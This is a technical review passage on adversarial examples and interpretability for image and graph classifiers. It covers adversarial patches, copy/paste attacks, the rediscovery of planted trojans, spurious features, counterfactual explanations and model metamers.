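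*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that when adversarial training reduces superposition, it does so by discarding non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store. The experiment uses the same toy network of 100 features and 20 hidden units. Elimadi made 30 features robust by multiplying them by 6, and the other 70 non-robust by multiplying them by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. At the two highest levels, the standard network kept all 100.

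The match is exact partly because the design makes any other outcome unlikely. The attack budget is 10% of the average input size, which depends mostly on the strong features. At a sparsity of 0.80, the budget is about 1.3, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attack can be several times larger than any weak feature. Elimadi also chose the sparsity range because the effect appears there. The network reconstructs its input rather than predicting labels, so "non-robust" here means only that a feature is weak, whereas Ilyas and colleagues also require it to be linked to a class. The experiment shows that the proposed causal chain can occur, but not how often it does in trained classifiers.

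### Where the two accounts conflict and where they fit

Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to the data. In their account, the pattern is faint compared with the perturbation budget, so any model that uses it is vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues instead attribute fragility to how the network encodes the feature. The same feature can be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the others and fragile in one that does not.

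Superposition and faint predictive patterns can each cause adversarial examples without the other. In the two-number example, a linear classifier with no superposition is vulnerable through x₂. In the task of Stevinson and colleagues, compression alone made networks vulnerable, and attacks stopped succeeding when there was a dimension for every class. Overfitting is a third cause, as in Nakkiran's example with black and white images.

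The relabelling result is easier to explain with features in the data. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations carry interfering mixtures of useful features, which a new network could learn from, but they did not test this. Their explanation works only if different networks have similar overlaps between features. Stevinson and colleagues found that vision transformers trained from different random starts often developed similar overlaps between classes. If the explanation is right, Nakkiran's adversarial examples, which do not transfer between networks, would exploit overlaps specific to one network. Running the relabelling experiment on the artificial task, where the correct class of every perturbed input is known, would test whether interference alone can teach a new network the true classes.

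These accounts fit together best if each describes a different stage. Correlations in the data determine which patterns are worth learning and which features are active together. Limited capacity then forces some features to overlap, and an attack can use both the faint patterns and the overlaps. Adversarial training may drop features, rearrange them or, if there is spare capacity, add more. A fall in measured superposition is therefore poor evidence that a model has dropped its non-robust features. A more direct test is to attack the model, relabel the resulting examples and train a new classifier on them.

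## Finding features that people can name

The relabelling experiment can show that an attack exploits patterns that predict the class, but it does not identify those patterns. A pixel perturbation usually looks like faint noise, so an analyst learns little from it except that the label can flip. To find a cause they can name, such as water or a bird feeder, analysts have to search over changes that people recognise. Researchers have optimised patches through an image generator, labelled the neurons of robust models, and searched for realistic edits that change a prediction. Each method produces a hypothesis about the model that must be tested separately.

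### Patches from an image generator

An image generator is a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used one to attack an ImageNet classifier, including with adversarial patches. Small changes to the generator's internal activations alter shapes, colours and objects, whereas small changes to pixels mostly add noise.

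1. Choose a source class, such as "bee", and a target class, such as "fly".
2. Generate a square patch that covers a sixteenth of the image. Transform it at random and paste it at a random place in a random photograph of the source class.
3. Compute the classifier's loss for the target class, and add a penalty for fine pixel-level variation.
4. Adjust the generator's internal activations by gradient descent to lower the total, and repeat from step 2 with a new photograph and a new place.

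Since the photograph and the position keep changing, the patch cannot depend on the details of one image. It could still succeed by looking like a fly, the target class, and the analyst would learn nothing from that. Casper and colleagues therefore added optional "disguise" terms to the loss. One penalises patches that a network trained to detect generated images rates as artificial. The others use a second classifier to penalise patches that resemble no particular class and patches that resemble the target.

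In tests with random target classes, patches made this way fooled the classifier more effectively than patches optimised pixel by pixel. Ordinary photographs of the target class, shrunk to patch size, gave that class a mean confidence of 0.2%. The team printed the ten best of 100 disguised patches and photographed each beside nine household objects. Mean confidence in the target class was 31% in these photographs, with wide variation, so the patches kept more than half of the effect they had in digital tests.

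In the attack meant to make the classifier label a bee as a fly, the pixel patch was a dense texture with no recognisable object, while the generated patch showed coloured circles. The circles suggest the hypothesis that this classifier labels a bee as a fly when colourful balls are beside it. But the patch might also work through a faint non-robust feature that the optimiser added to the circles. Casper and colleagues call such patterns "hidden motifs", and people cannot rule them out by looking at the patch.

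### Pasting in real objects

They tested the description by pasting in a photograph of a real object that fits it. In one picture of a bee, the classifier gave "bee" 55% confidence. With a traffic light pasted in, it gave "fly" 97%. Nobody had optimised the traffic light's pixels against this classifier, so the change probably came from the coloured discs rather than a hidden motif.

Casper and colleagues built four such "copy/paste" attacks, trying at most ten natural objects for three of them. They illustrate each attack with the six of fifty photographs on which the target's confidence rose most. These examples prove that such errors exist but don't measure how often they occur. They also show that the source class matters. The patches for misclassifying bees as flies looked different from those for misclassifying traffic lights as flies, so the method finds combinations of features as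 well as single ones.

A year later, *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) removed the human guesswork. Its program, SNAFUE, generates ten patches for an attack and records the classifier's last-layer activations for each. It searches 265,457 natural images for the 300 with the most similar activations, leaving out any for which the classifier ranks the target among its top ten classes. It then pastes each candidate into 50 source photographs and keeps the ten that most raise the classifier's confidence in the target class.

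They ran SNAFUE on every ImageNet class, targeting the five classes that the network most confused with it. Of the 50,000 resulting natural patches, 6.9% made the network classify at least half of the source photographs as the target. As a control, they screened patches cut from the centre of target-class photographs in the same way, and 10.4% of those met the same threshold. This control is demanding, because a picture containing a piece of the target arguably deserves the target's label. The natural patches showed objects that the network did not rank near the target, yet they succeeded about two thirds as often as the control patches.

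Some errors have an obvious source in the training data. For instance, a cat in the image makes the network label an envelope as a carton, and a small child makes it label a tandem bicycle as a tricycle. Other errors, such as labeling red cars as fiddler crabs, seem to come from how the network represents images.

The method mostly failed between unrelated classes. In 100 attacks from items of clothing to traffic objects, the generated patches usually fooled the network on more than half of the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did. SNAFUE had chosen those natural patches because their activations most resembled those of the generated ones, so the gap suggests that much of a generated patch's effect comes from something real objects lack. The name an analyst gives a feature after looking at a generated patch is therefore a guess until pasting in a real object confirms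 it.

### Rediscovering planted faults

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in an ordinary network, so it is hard to know what a search has missed. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by planting faults in a network, as described in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They altered a small part of ImageNet's training set so that a classifier would learn twelve trojans, which are associations between a trigger and a wrong label.

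Four of the triggers were small patches inserted into the image, such as a smiley emoji that made the model label the image a bullfrog. Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as the texture of jaguar fur. The other four were objects already present in photographs, such as a fork, which made the model label the image a cicada. The patch and style trojans worked on 82% to 100% of validation images with the trigger, and the natural-object trojans worked on 31% to 43%.

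The team then gave nine search methods the faulty network and the target class, but no images with the trigger. Each method produced ten pictures per trojan. A separate group of 100 people judged each method's pictures, choosing the trigger from eight options, so guessing would score 12.5%. No individual method reached an average of 50%, though generator-based patches and SNAFUE were among the best. No method reliably helped people find the style triggers. Sixteen saliency-map methods were tested on an easier task, locating a patch trigger in images that contained it. Most struggled to do better than a simple edge detector.

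A score just below 50% probably overstates how useful the methods are for debugging, because people looking for an unknown fault do not get a list of eight candidates that includes the answer. Casper and colleagues also note that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, which makes them easier to find than natural errors. With only twelve trojans, the ranking of the methods could easily change on another set.

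A public competition followed. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report that the previous best method had helped people find the trigger 49% of the time, and that Yun's team beat it by fine-tuning a generator to produce adversarial patches. Entrants also had to name four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant) without a list of options. Yun's team found all four, and the entry that used SNAFUE found only the spoon.

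One other entry, Nicolson's TextCAVs, also found all four without using an attack. It translates words into directions in the network's activation space and measures how strongly each direction affects the class score. Both successful entries compared the faulty network with a clean one, which helped exclude features that any ImageNet classifier would associate with the target. An analyst who suspects an ordinary training error has no clean copy, because every network trained on the same data may share the error. Style triggers remained hard to find in this round too.

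### Labelling the neurons of a robust model

Generated patches show what can push a prediction towards a class, but not which features the classifier ordinarily uses for that class. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) looked for these features by examining the last-layer neurons of a robust ResNet-50, a common image classifier. They divide features into core ones, which are always part of the object, and spurious ones, which tend to appear with the object but are not part of it. Their procedure for each class has five steps.

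1. Average each neuron's activation over the training images that the robust model assigns to the class, and multiply by the neuron's weight in the class score. A neuron with a mean activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1 to the score.
2. Keep the five neurons with the largest contributions.
3. For each neuron, collect the five images that activate it most, with heatmaps of where it responds.
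4. Change the pixels of those images to raise the neuron's activation further. In a robust model this exaggerates something visible, while in a standard model it mostly adds noise.
5. Show all this to five paid workers, who decide whether the neuron responds to the main object, another object or the background. The majority decides.

Step 4 identifies the feature when a heatmap is ambiguous. One heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it. Changing the image to raise the feature's activation added more wires, which indicates that the feature responds to wires rather than to the cougar.

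Workers reviewed 1,160 neurons, five for each of 232 classes, and marked 160 of them as spurious, spread over 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious. Singla and Feizi then used each neuron to mark its feature in 65 training images of the class. Workers compared the images that activated each neuron most and least strongly, and judged that the heatmaps showed the same feature for 152 of the 160 spurious neurons. A few judgements per neuron thus produced masks for tens of thousands of images.

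The masks make it possible to test any classifier, including standard ones. Singla and Feizi corrupt the marked region with noise:

x + σ (z ⊙ m)

Here z is random Gaussian noise, σ sets its strength, and m is the mask, with values near 1 on the feature and near 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each pixel's noise by its mask value. They chose noise over blacking out the region because a black rectangle is unfamiliar to the network, which could itself lower accuracy.

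A standard ResNet-50 correctly labelled 95.4% of the images in the class "drake" (a male duck). Noise with σ = 0.25 on any spurious feature, such as water, cut its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while the same noise on any core feature, such as the bird's head, cut it by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature cut accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. Across all classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions.

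Regions differ in size, so noise of the same strength can change a lake more in total than a head. Singla and Feizi repeated the test on selected classes with roughly equal total noise and saw similar trends. The standard network therefore needs the water to recognise a drake, but the test does not show whether water without a duck would be enough. The method also relies on features that occupy a place in the image, so it can miss attributes that a heatmap cannot isolate, such as a person's gender.

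### How far the findings carry over to standard models

The noise test covers standard networks, but the features it tests were chosen using a robust one. That list of features may be skewed, because adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features. Suppose a model has to predict a quantity equal to a core feature x₁, and a spurious feature x₂ almost always has the same value. The weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) then predict equally well. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, the worst perturbation shifts the first model's output by ε and the second's by 0.71ε, because the attacker has to divide the budget between two features. Adversarial training therefore favours the model that uses the spurious feature.

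With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can change both features by ε at once, so both models' outputs shift by ε and the advantage disappears. The advantage returns if the spurious feature varies on a larger scale. For example, if x₂ = 3x₁, the output of the model with weights (0, ⅓) shifts by only ε/3.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, derived the adversarial loss for linear regression in general and found this pattern. They also tested twenty robust ImageNet networks on pictures of objects placed on new backgrounds, and measured how much accuracy fell when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own. Accuracy fell more than in the matching standard network for nine of the ten networks trained with ℓ2 attacks and five of the ten trained with ℓ∞ attacks. One ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 lost 18.9%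 of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the standard version. Singla and Feizi's robust model was also a ResNet-50 trained with ℓ2 attacks, so it probably relied on backgrounds more than the networks that people deploy.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, checked the transfer with real photographs. They call a spurious feature harmful if it triggers the class without the object. Their search also starts from a robust model, but it uses combinations of neurons. For each class, they apply principal component analysis to the neurons' contributions to the class score to find the combinations that vary most among the training images. Then they attack a plain grey image to raise one component within an ℓ2 budget. If a bird feeder appears and the model confidently predicts "hummingbird", the feeder may be a spurious feature.

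One person reviewed ten components for each of the 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, and a second person checked what the first had found. They agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes. In a comparison on the class "hummingbird", the Salient ImageNet method missed the feeder because its top neurons responded to similar groups of images.

Next, the team collected 75 photographs for each of 100 features, showing the feature without the object, and measured how well various classifiers separate these from real test images of the class. AUC is the chance that a random image of the class gets a higher score for that class than a random image with only the feature. A classifier that ignores the feature should have an AUC close to 1. The last column gives the AUC after a correction that reduces the influence of the spurious components.

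| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | AUC | AUC after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on a larger dataset | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B, first trained on a larger dataset | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |

Standard classifiers clearly respond to many of these features, though less than the robust model does. However, the way the photographs were selected biases this comparison. The robust model's own components ranked the candidates, which makes its score look worse. A photograph also qualified only if at least two of four classifiers mistook it for the class. Three of the four were standard, so every image had already fooled at least one standard classifier before the evaluation. A feature that only the robust model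 used could not have produced 75 such images, so we cannot use the dataset to determine what share of the 322 features standard classifiers also use.

The correction provides a second kind of evidence that standard networks contain something corresponding to the robust model's spurious component. In each standard network, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for the direction that varies most closely with that component and removed its positive contribution to the class score. Accuracy hardly changed and AUC rose, but by at most 0.025 in the table's standard networks, compared with 0.133 in the robust one. Either the directions match only loosely, or the standard networks rely on the spurious feature mostly through other directions.

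A robust model is a good source of candidate features that the deployed standard model may use, but each candidate needs to be tested on the standard model, by adding noise to the feature or by using photographs that contain only that feature. The list of candidates will also omit any non-robust features that the standard model uses.

Recent work has mostly automated the naming. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to describe what individual neurons respond to. It compares its descriptions with those of DEXTER, a 2025 method, on six Salient ImageNet classes, three that rely heavily on spurious features and three that rely mainly on core ones. The network in that comparison is again a robust ResNet-50, so better descriptions do not by themselves show whether a deployed model uses the features they describe.

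### Counterfactual explanations as restricted attacks

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that gets a different prediction, such as the loan application that the bank would have accepted. Its definition is almost the same as that of the smallest adversarial perturbation. For a targeted attack, which aims at a chosen class c′, an optimiser can replace the condition on the label with a loss J. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, write the problem as:

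minimise α · d(x, x₀) + J(f, x, c′)

where x₀ is the original input, f is the model, d measures distance and α sets how much distance matters. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, give the usual definition of a counterfactual, which Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. In the same symbols it is:

minimise d(x, x₀) + λ · J(f, x, c′)

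Dividing the first objective by α gives the second, with λ = 1/α. The two then differ only in the choice of distance and the set of changes that the search may consider. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explicitly include such a set in their general definition of an adversarial perturbation, so a counterfactual is an adversarial example with a particular set of allowed changes.

The restriction can change the answer. Suppose a lender uses the linear classifier from the first section, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, to decide on loans, and refuses an applicant at (0, 0), who scores −5. The nearest point on the boundary is (0.6, 0.8), at a distance of 1. If x₂ is the applicant's age, the applicant can't make that change. With x₂ fixed, the applicant can still reach the boundary, but only by raising x₁ by 1.67 instead of 0.6.

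For photographs, an unrestricted search for counterfactuals returns noise. Wachter and colleagues suggested separating counterfactuals from attacks by using a distance that favours meaningful changes over many tiny scattered ones, and by requiring that the result could have come from the real data. The second condition is not enough, because a generator can produce images that look realistic and still fool a classifier. Browne and Swift argued in 2020 that no distance can separate the two either, and that they differ only in the meaning of the changed features. Zaher and colleagues disagree, and their method is an attempt to build such a distance.

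### Keeping the edit meaningful

The simplest way to keep a counterfactual image realistic is to generate it with a robust classifier. Following the classifier's gradient from one class towards another changes visible features, for the same reason that Neuhaus and colleagues could draw a bird feeder on a grey image. But the counterfactual then explains the robust classifier, so explaining a standard one requires another way to keep the changes realistic.

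Many methods use a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in small steps. According to *FiRe* (2026), the early method DiME steers those steps with the gradient of the target-class score from the classifier being explained. But the intermediate images are noisy, and classifiers trained on clean photographs can give poor gradients on them. Some methods estimate the clean image first, which introduces other errors. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to decide which regions can be edited, so that the rest of the image stays the same.

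*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) removes the separate classifier by building one into the generator, with a layer of named concepts that users can switch on and off. This makes the edits easier to read, but they explain only the built-in classifier, so a company that wants to understand a model already in use would still need one of the other methods.

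Zaher and colleagues keep the standard classifier but measure distance with a robust one. Their method turns an image of a cat into one of a dog using three networks: the classifier to explain, a generator, and a robust ResNet-50 that measures how much the image has changed.

1. Find the generator code z₀ that reproduces the photograph of the cat, and the code z_T for any photograph of a dog.
2. Place a series of intermediate codes between them, each of which the generator g can turn into an image.
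3. With both ends fixed, adjust the intermediate codes to minimise the path's energy, E. This is the sum of the squared differences between the robust network's activations on neighbouring images.
4. Release the dog end and minimise E + λ · ℓ(f(g(z_T)), dog), where ℓ is the loss of the classifier being explained. Start with a small λ and increase it.
5. At intervals, find the images on the path that the classifier already labels "dog", make the one closest to the cat the new end, fill in the shortened path with new intermediate codes, and continue.

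The energy adds up squared differences across several layers of the robust network, scaling each layer by its size. Squaring favours gradual change, because one jump of length 4 adds 16 to the energy, while four steps of length 1 add 4 in total. The path that minimises the energy is a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line when distance is measured with the robust network. The search starts from a real dog and works back towards the cat, which makes it harder to reach an adversarial shortcut, where the standard classifier's label flips while the image hardly changes.

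On animal photographs, the method changed the classifier's label in 95% of cases, compared with 92% to 98% for four older methods. Its images were much closer to the originals when distance was measured with a robust network (0.31, compared with 1.75 for the next best method). One older method's images were closer pixel by pixel (0.73 compared with 1.14), but many of them were adversarial examples with no meaningful change.

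The distance of 0.31 comes from a different robust network from the one that guided the search. This is a sensible precaution, but adversarial training gives robust networks much in common, so a method that minimises distance in one will tend to score well in another. Standard measures of realism and similarity also favoured the new method, by smaller margins. All of these measures concern the images, and none shows that the classifier changed its label because of the features a viewer would notice.

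### What the generator or guide adds

Suppose a classifier tells dogs from cats by their ears alone. In the generator's training photographs, floppy ears usually come with long muzzles, so when the search changes the ears, the muzzle grows too. A viewer who sees both changes in the counterfactual will reasonably conclude that the classifier uses both features.

The method of Zaher and colleagues is vulnerable to this because its path begins with a complete dog. The dog's muzzle, fur and posture are present before the explained classifier has any influence on the path. Later steps pull the result back towards the cat and remove much of this material, but the robust network's distance determines what they remove, and the generator still has to produce a plausible animal. Text prompts can add content in the same way. *FiRe* does not compare its method directly with methods that use text or other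 supervision, because these draw on information beyond the target classifier.

Tagade and Rumbelow avoided generators for a similar reason in their entry to the 2024 trojan competition. They optimised pixels directly with only light constraints, accepting less recognisable pictures to keep out plausible details that the network had never learned. Their entry identified three of the four secret triggers.

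A robust guide can also hide features the model does use. It gives little weight to changes in non-robust features or steers the search away from them, but a standard classifier may depend on those features. If the classifier in the example relied on a faint fur texture, the generator might reproduce that texture along with the dog's visible parts. The texture would then flip the label while the viewer attributed the change to the ears, so the problem of hidden motifs can also occur in a realistic image.

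The paste test helps here too. An analyst can copy the new ears and the new muzzle separately into the original photograph and record how each changes the classifier's score. If only the ears change the score, the change to the muzzle came from the generator. Ears from a photograph of another floppy-eared dog make a stricter test, because they lack any faint pattern the search produced. Pasting leaves visible edges, so the analyst should also paste in another cat's ears and subtract any effect this has.

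Another check is to run the same search on a second classifier, trained on data in which only the muzzle predicts the label. If both searches return the same altered face, its details come from the generator and the guide rather than from the classifiers.

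## Measuring what a model ignores

One way to measure what a model ignores is to reverse the usual attack and search for large changes to an input that leave the model's prediction or internal activations unchanged. Every classifier needs some invariances, because a picture of a cat should keep its label when the cat moves across the frame, but others are faults. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) distinguish two kinds of classifier error. A classifier is too sensitive if a change to the input alters its label but not the label a person would give, which ordinary attacks exploit. It is too invariant if the change alters the person's label but not its own.

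Much invariance is unavoidable. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and an ImageNet classifier reduces them to 1,000 class scores, so vast numbers of different images must share the same scores. Researchers need to test whether the images that a network treats as equivalent also look like the same thing to people.

### Building a metamer

In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look identical. A model metamer is an input made to produce the same activations as a reference input at a chosen layer. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes how to build one.

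1. Feed a natural image to the network and record all the activations A at the chosen layer.
2. Start from an image of random noise and record its activations A′ at the same layer.
3. Hold the weights fixed and adjust the pixels by gradient descent to lower ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖.
4. Stop after 24,000 steps, halving the largest allowed step every 3,000.
5. Discard the result unless it passes two checks on the match.

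The choice of layer determines how much the metamer has to preserve. Later layers receive the input only through earlier ones, so a match at one layer carries forward to every later layer and to the label, while activations in earlier layers can still differ. Invariance can therefore only grow with depth, and comparing metamers from successive layers shows where a network discards something that people use. In networks whose connections skip layers, a match is only guaranteed to carry forward from points where all the branches meet, so Feather and colleagues match activations there.

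The checks are needed because gradient descent never reaches an exact match. Any two photographs produce somewhat similar activations, so the team measured the similarity of a million random pairs of training examples. A metamer had to match its reference more closely than these pairs matched each other, on two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio. The network also had to give both images the same label. The comparison with random pairs is a lenient test, but typical correlations were close to 1, and the remaining differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people could recognise.

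The search can stall because a ReLU passes no gradient when its input is negative, and a noise image gives many units negative inputs. When matching a layer just after a ReLU, Feather and colleagues therefore set that ReLU's gradient to 1 everywhere.

The result depends heavily on the starting point, as the linear classifier from the first section shows. Its score is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, and the reference (3, 1) scores 8. A search that starts at (−1, −2), where the score is −16, moves along the weights (3, 4) until the score reaches 8, at (1.88, 1.84). A search that starts at (100, −80) ends at (103.96, −74.72). Both results are exact metamers of (3, 1). Gradient descent moved each point only along the weights, so its position along the ignored direction (4, −3) did not change.

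When a search for a metamer starts from noise, it leaves the noise in place wherever the noise doesn't affect the network's response. A metamer that looks like noise therefore proves that the network treats at least one noise-like image as equivalent to the photograph, but not that most of the equivalent images look like noise.

### Exact metamers in invertible networks

Jacobsen and colleagues avoided approximate matching by building a classifier F that can run backwards. Its output has as many numbers as its input. A few of them, z_s, are the class scores. The rest, z_n, have no effect on the label, but the network needs them to reconstruct the input. To make a metamer, they took the class scores from one image and the remaining numbers from another, and ran the network backwards:

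x_met = F⁻¹(z_s of the first image, z_n of the second image)

The linear classifier becomes invertible if we add a second output, 4x₁ − 3x₂, that does not affect the label. The outputs are then (8, 9) for the input (3, 1) and (−16, 2) for (−1, −2). If we take the first output from (3, 1) and the second from (−1, −2), we get (8, 2), and the input that produces it is (1.88, 1.84). Gradient descent reached the same point when it started from (−1, −2). In a linear model, the input that supplies the second output has the same role as the starting point of gradient descent.

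In networks trained on handwritten digits and on ImageNet, the combined images looked like the image that had supplied z_n. The visible content could come from any class while all 1,000 class probabilities stayed identical. The invertible ImageNet network misclassified 29.5% of test images, compared with 24.7% for a ResNet-50 and 30.4% for a ResNet-18, so its accuracy was typical for the time. An approximate, gradient-based version of the method gave the same result on a ResNet-152, which is not invertible, so invertibility was not the cause.

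A synthetic task shows that more data would not necessarily help. Each input is a point in 100 dimensions on one of two spheres, with radius 1 or 10, and the classifier has to predict which one. The classifier reached 100% accuracy, yet Jacobsen and colleagues could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its prediction. A second classifier, trained only on z_n, did not make this mistake, so the numbers the first classifier ignored contained information about the class.

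They trace the fault to cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which rewards class scores that predict the label but does not penalise a network for leaving other evidence unused. They propose training a second classifier to predict the class from the unused numbers, z_n, while the main network learns to make it fail. This pushes evidence about the class into the scores. Their proof that this works assumes that z_n does not become more informative about the class when the inputs change.

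Matching only the class scores is the loosest version of the test, since it fixes just 1,000 of 150,528 numbers. Combining z_s from one image with z_n from another can also produce inputs that would never arise naturally, because the two are not independent in real photographs. The experiment shows that the scores omit most of what people use to tell classes apart, but finding where the network loses that information requires matching at an earlier layer.

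### Inverting robust representations

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared standard and robust versions of ResNet-50 using metamers of the last layer before the class scores. Like Ilyas and colleagues when they built their filtered training sets, they started from a different photograph instead of noise. With the standard network, the result looked almost identical to the starting photograph, although its activations nearly matched the target's. With the robust network, the result resembled the target whichever image the search started from, although fine details differed.

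The standard network's image is an adversarial example relative to the starting photograph, because a faint change has moved the network's activations a long way. It is also a metamer of the target, though people would not recognise it as the target. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the same input can show too much sensitivity or too much invariance, depending on which image it is compared with. This is one reason adversarial training, which targets sensitivity, could also remove some unwanted invariances. It offers less protection against metamers that are far from every natural image, because its attacks never start from such images.

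Robust training might have blocked only the shortcuts close to each photograph. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the pixels could move from the starting image. Small changes were enough to bring the standard network's activations close to the target's. The robust network's activations did not come close until the limit was much larger than the one used in its training, so the effect of training extended well beyond the range of changes it covered directly. Inverting the robust network also worked for photographs of classes missing from the training set and for structured random patterns, so its last layer preserves general visual content as well as the cues for its own classes.

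### Whether people recognise metamers

Feather and colleagues measured how well people recognized metamers made from 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, chair and truck. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Random guessing would be correct about 6% of the time. In an earlier laboratory pilot, people classified 89% of natural photographs correctly, and the online participants did at least as well. Each comparison used about 20 participants, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

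The tests covered ten standard networks, five of them trained on datasets larger than ImageNet. In most networks, people could fully recognise metamers from the early layers, mainly because these still looked like the original photograph. Recognition fell from layer to layer and was close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified these images correctly. Two speech recognition networks showed the same pattern when people had to pick out a word from 793 possibilities.

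Networks trained without labels produced metamers about as unrecognisable as those from networks trained with labels, so labels are not the cause. Training on images with altered textures, which makes a network rely more on shape, did not make the metamers more recognisable either.

Metamers from all five adversarially trained image networks were easier to recognise than those from the matching standard networks, although late-layer metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not help. Penalising rough, noisy pixels during the search for metamers made a standard network's metamers more recognisable, but by less than adversarial training did. The penalty also defeats the purpose of the test, because the smoothness then comes from the search rather than the network.

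More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 image networks, robustness and recognisability were correlated (0.73), but mostly because adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier, were about equally robust, but the one designed to lose less information when it shrinks the image had much more recognisable metamers. The training procedure or the architecture must therefore affect recognisability in some way other than through robustness.

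A high recognition rate is weak evidence that a network represents images as people do. A network that copied its input would score perfectly, because its only metamer of a photograph would be the photograph itself. With 16 options, people can also do better than chance on badly distorted images. A low rate is more informative, because it shows that the layer has lost information people use to recognise the object.

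### Metamers for several networks at once

Other networks also failed to recognise most late-layer metamers, and their success rates correlated closely with people's. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. If so, matching several networks at once should cancel out many of these network-specific invariances.

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, matched several networks at once by alternating between them. The search takes ten steps towards matching the reference in one network, then ten in the next, and repeats this cycle 4,000 times. They tested layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth. With a set of four convolutional networks, which process an image starting from small local patches, metamers stayed recognisable even at the deepest layers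 tested. Recognition by other networks averaged 48%, 55% and 42% at the three depths, whereas the deepest metamers in most earlier experiments had scored below 20%.

The benefit depended on the architecture. Metamers from a set of vision transformers looked unnatural, and other networks recognised few of them. A set of robust transformers produced natural-looking metamers that other networks still often misclassified, so a metamer can evidently look natural without preserving the class. The study tested recognition with other networks, not people, so its description of the convolutional metamers as more "human-like" relies on the earlier finding that recognition by other networks correlates with recognition by people.

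An ensemble metamer has to satisfy every network's constraints, so it retains anything that at least one of them uses. If the result is recognisable, the networks jointly preserve the object, but any one of them might still ignore most of it. To find out what a single deployed network ignores, an analyst has to generate a metamer for that network alone.

### Metamers of graph networks

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, applied the idea to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. These networks combine each node's features, such as the words in a paper, with those of its neighbours. Xu, Jiang and colleagues kept the links fixed, started from random features, and adjusted them to match the first layer's activations on the original graph.

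On Cora, a citation dataset, the metamers for a standard graph network had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 to the original features, yet the network's label stayed the same for 96% of the nodes. On PubMed, another citation dataset, the figures were 0.22 and 99.9%. Networks that learn how much weight to give each neighbour usually had metamers closer to the originals.

Layer size explains part of this. If a node has d features and the layer responds to r independent directions among them, small changes along the other d − r directions have no effect. A layer with 16 units can respond to at most 16 directions, so if a node has 1,000 features, the layer ignores small changes along at least 984 directions. Widening the layer from 16 to 64 units made the metamers more like the originals. Adversarial training did too, and it gave the steadiest improvement of the three changes to architecture or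 training that Xu and colleagues compared.

The low similarity is also partly due to the random start, because two random lists of words share few entries. People can't judge such features by eye, so there is no equivalent of the recognition test for determining which ignored differences matter.

When Xu and colleagues varied the links instead, the search returned graphs almost identical in structure to the originals, but only about 80% of the labels matched. They infer that metamers with a different structure do not exist for these models, but the evidence shows only that this search did not find any. Gradient descent is less reliable for links because each link is either present or absent.

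### Searching for the most distant equivalent

The metamer objective does not reward difference from the reference, so any difference is left over from the starting point. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze to search for difference directly. The method maximises the distance from a reference image at one layer while keeping the activation of a single later unit, such as the output for "cup", as close as possible to its original value.

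The method differs from the metamer search in three ways. It holds one number fixed instead of a whole layer. It uses an evolutionary algorithm, which needs activations but not gradients, so it could in principle work on recordings from a brain. It also adjusts the input of an image generator instead of adjusting pixels.

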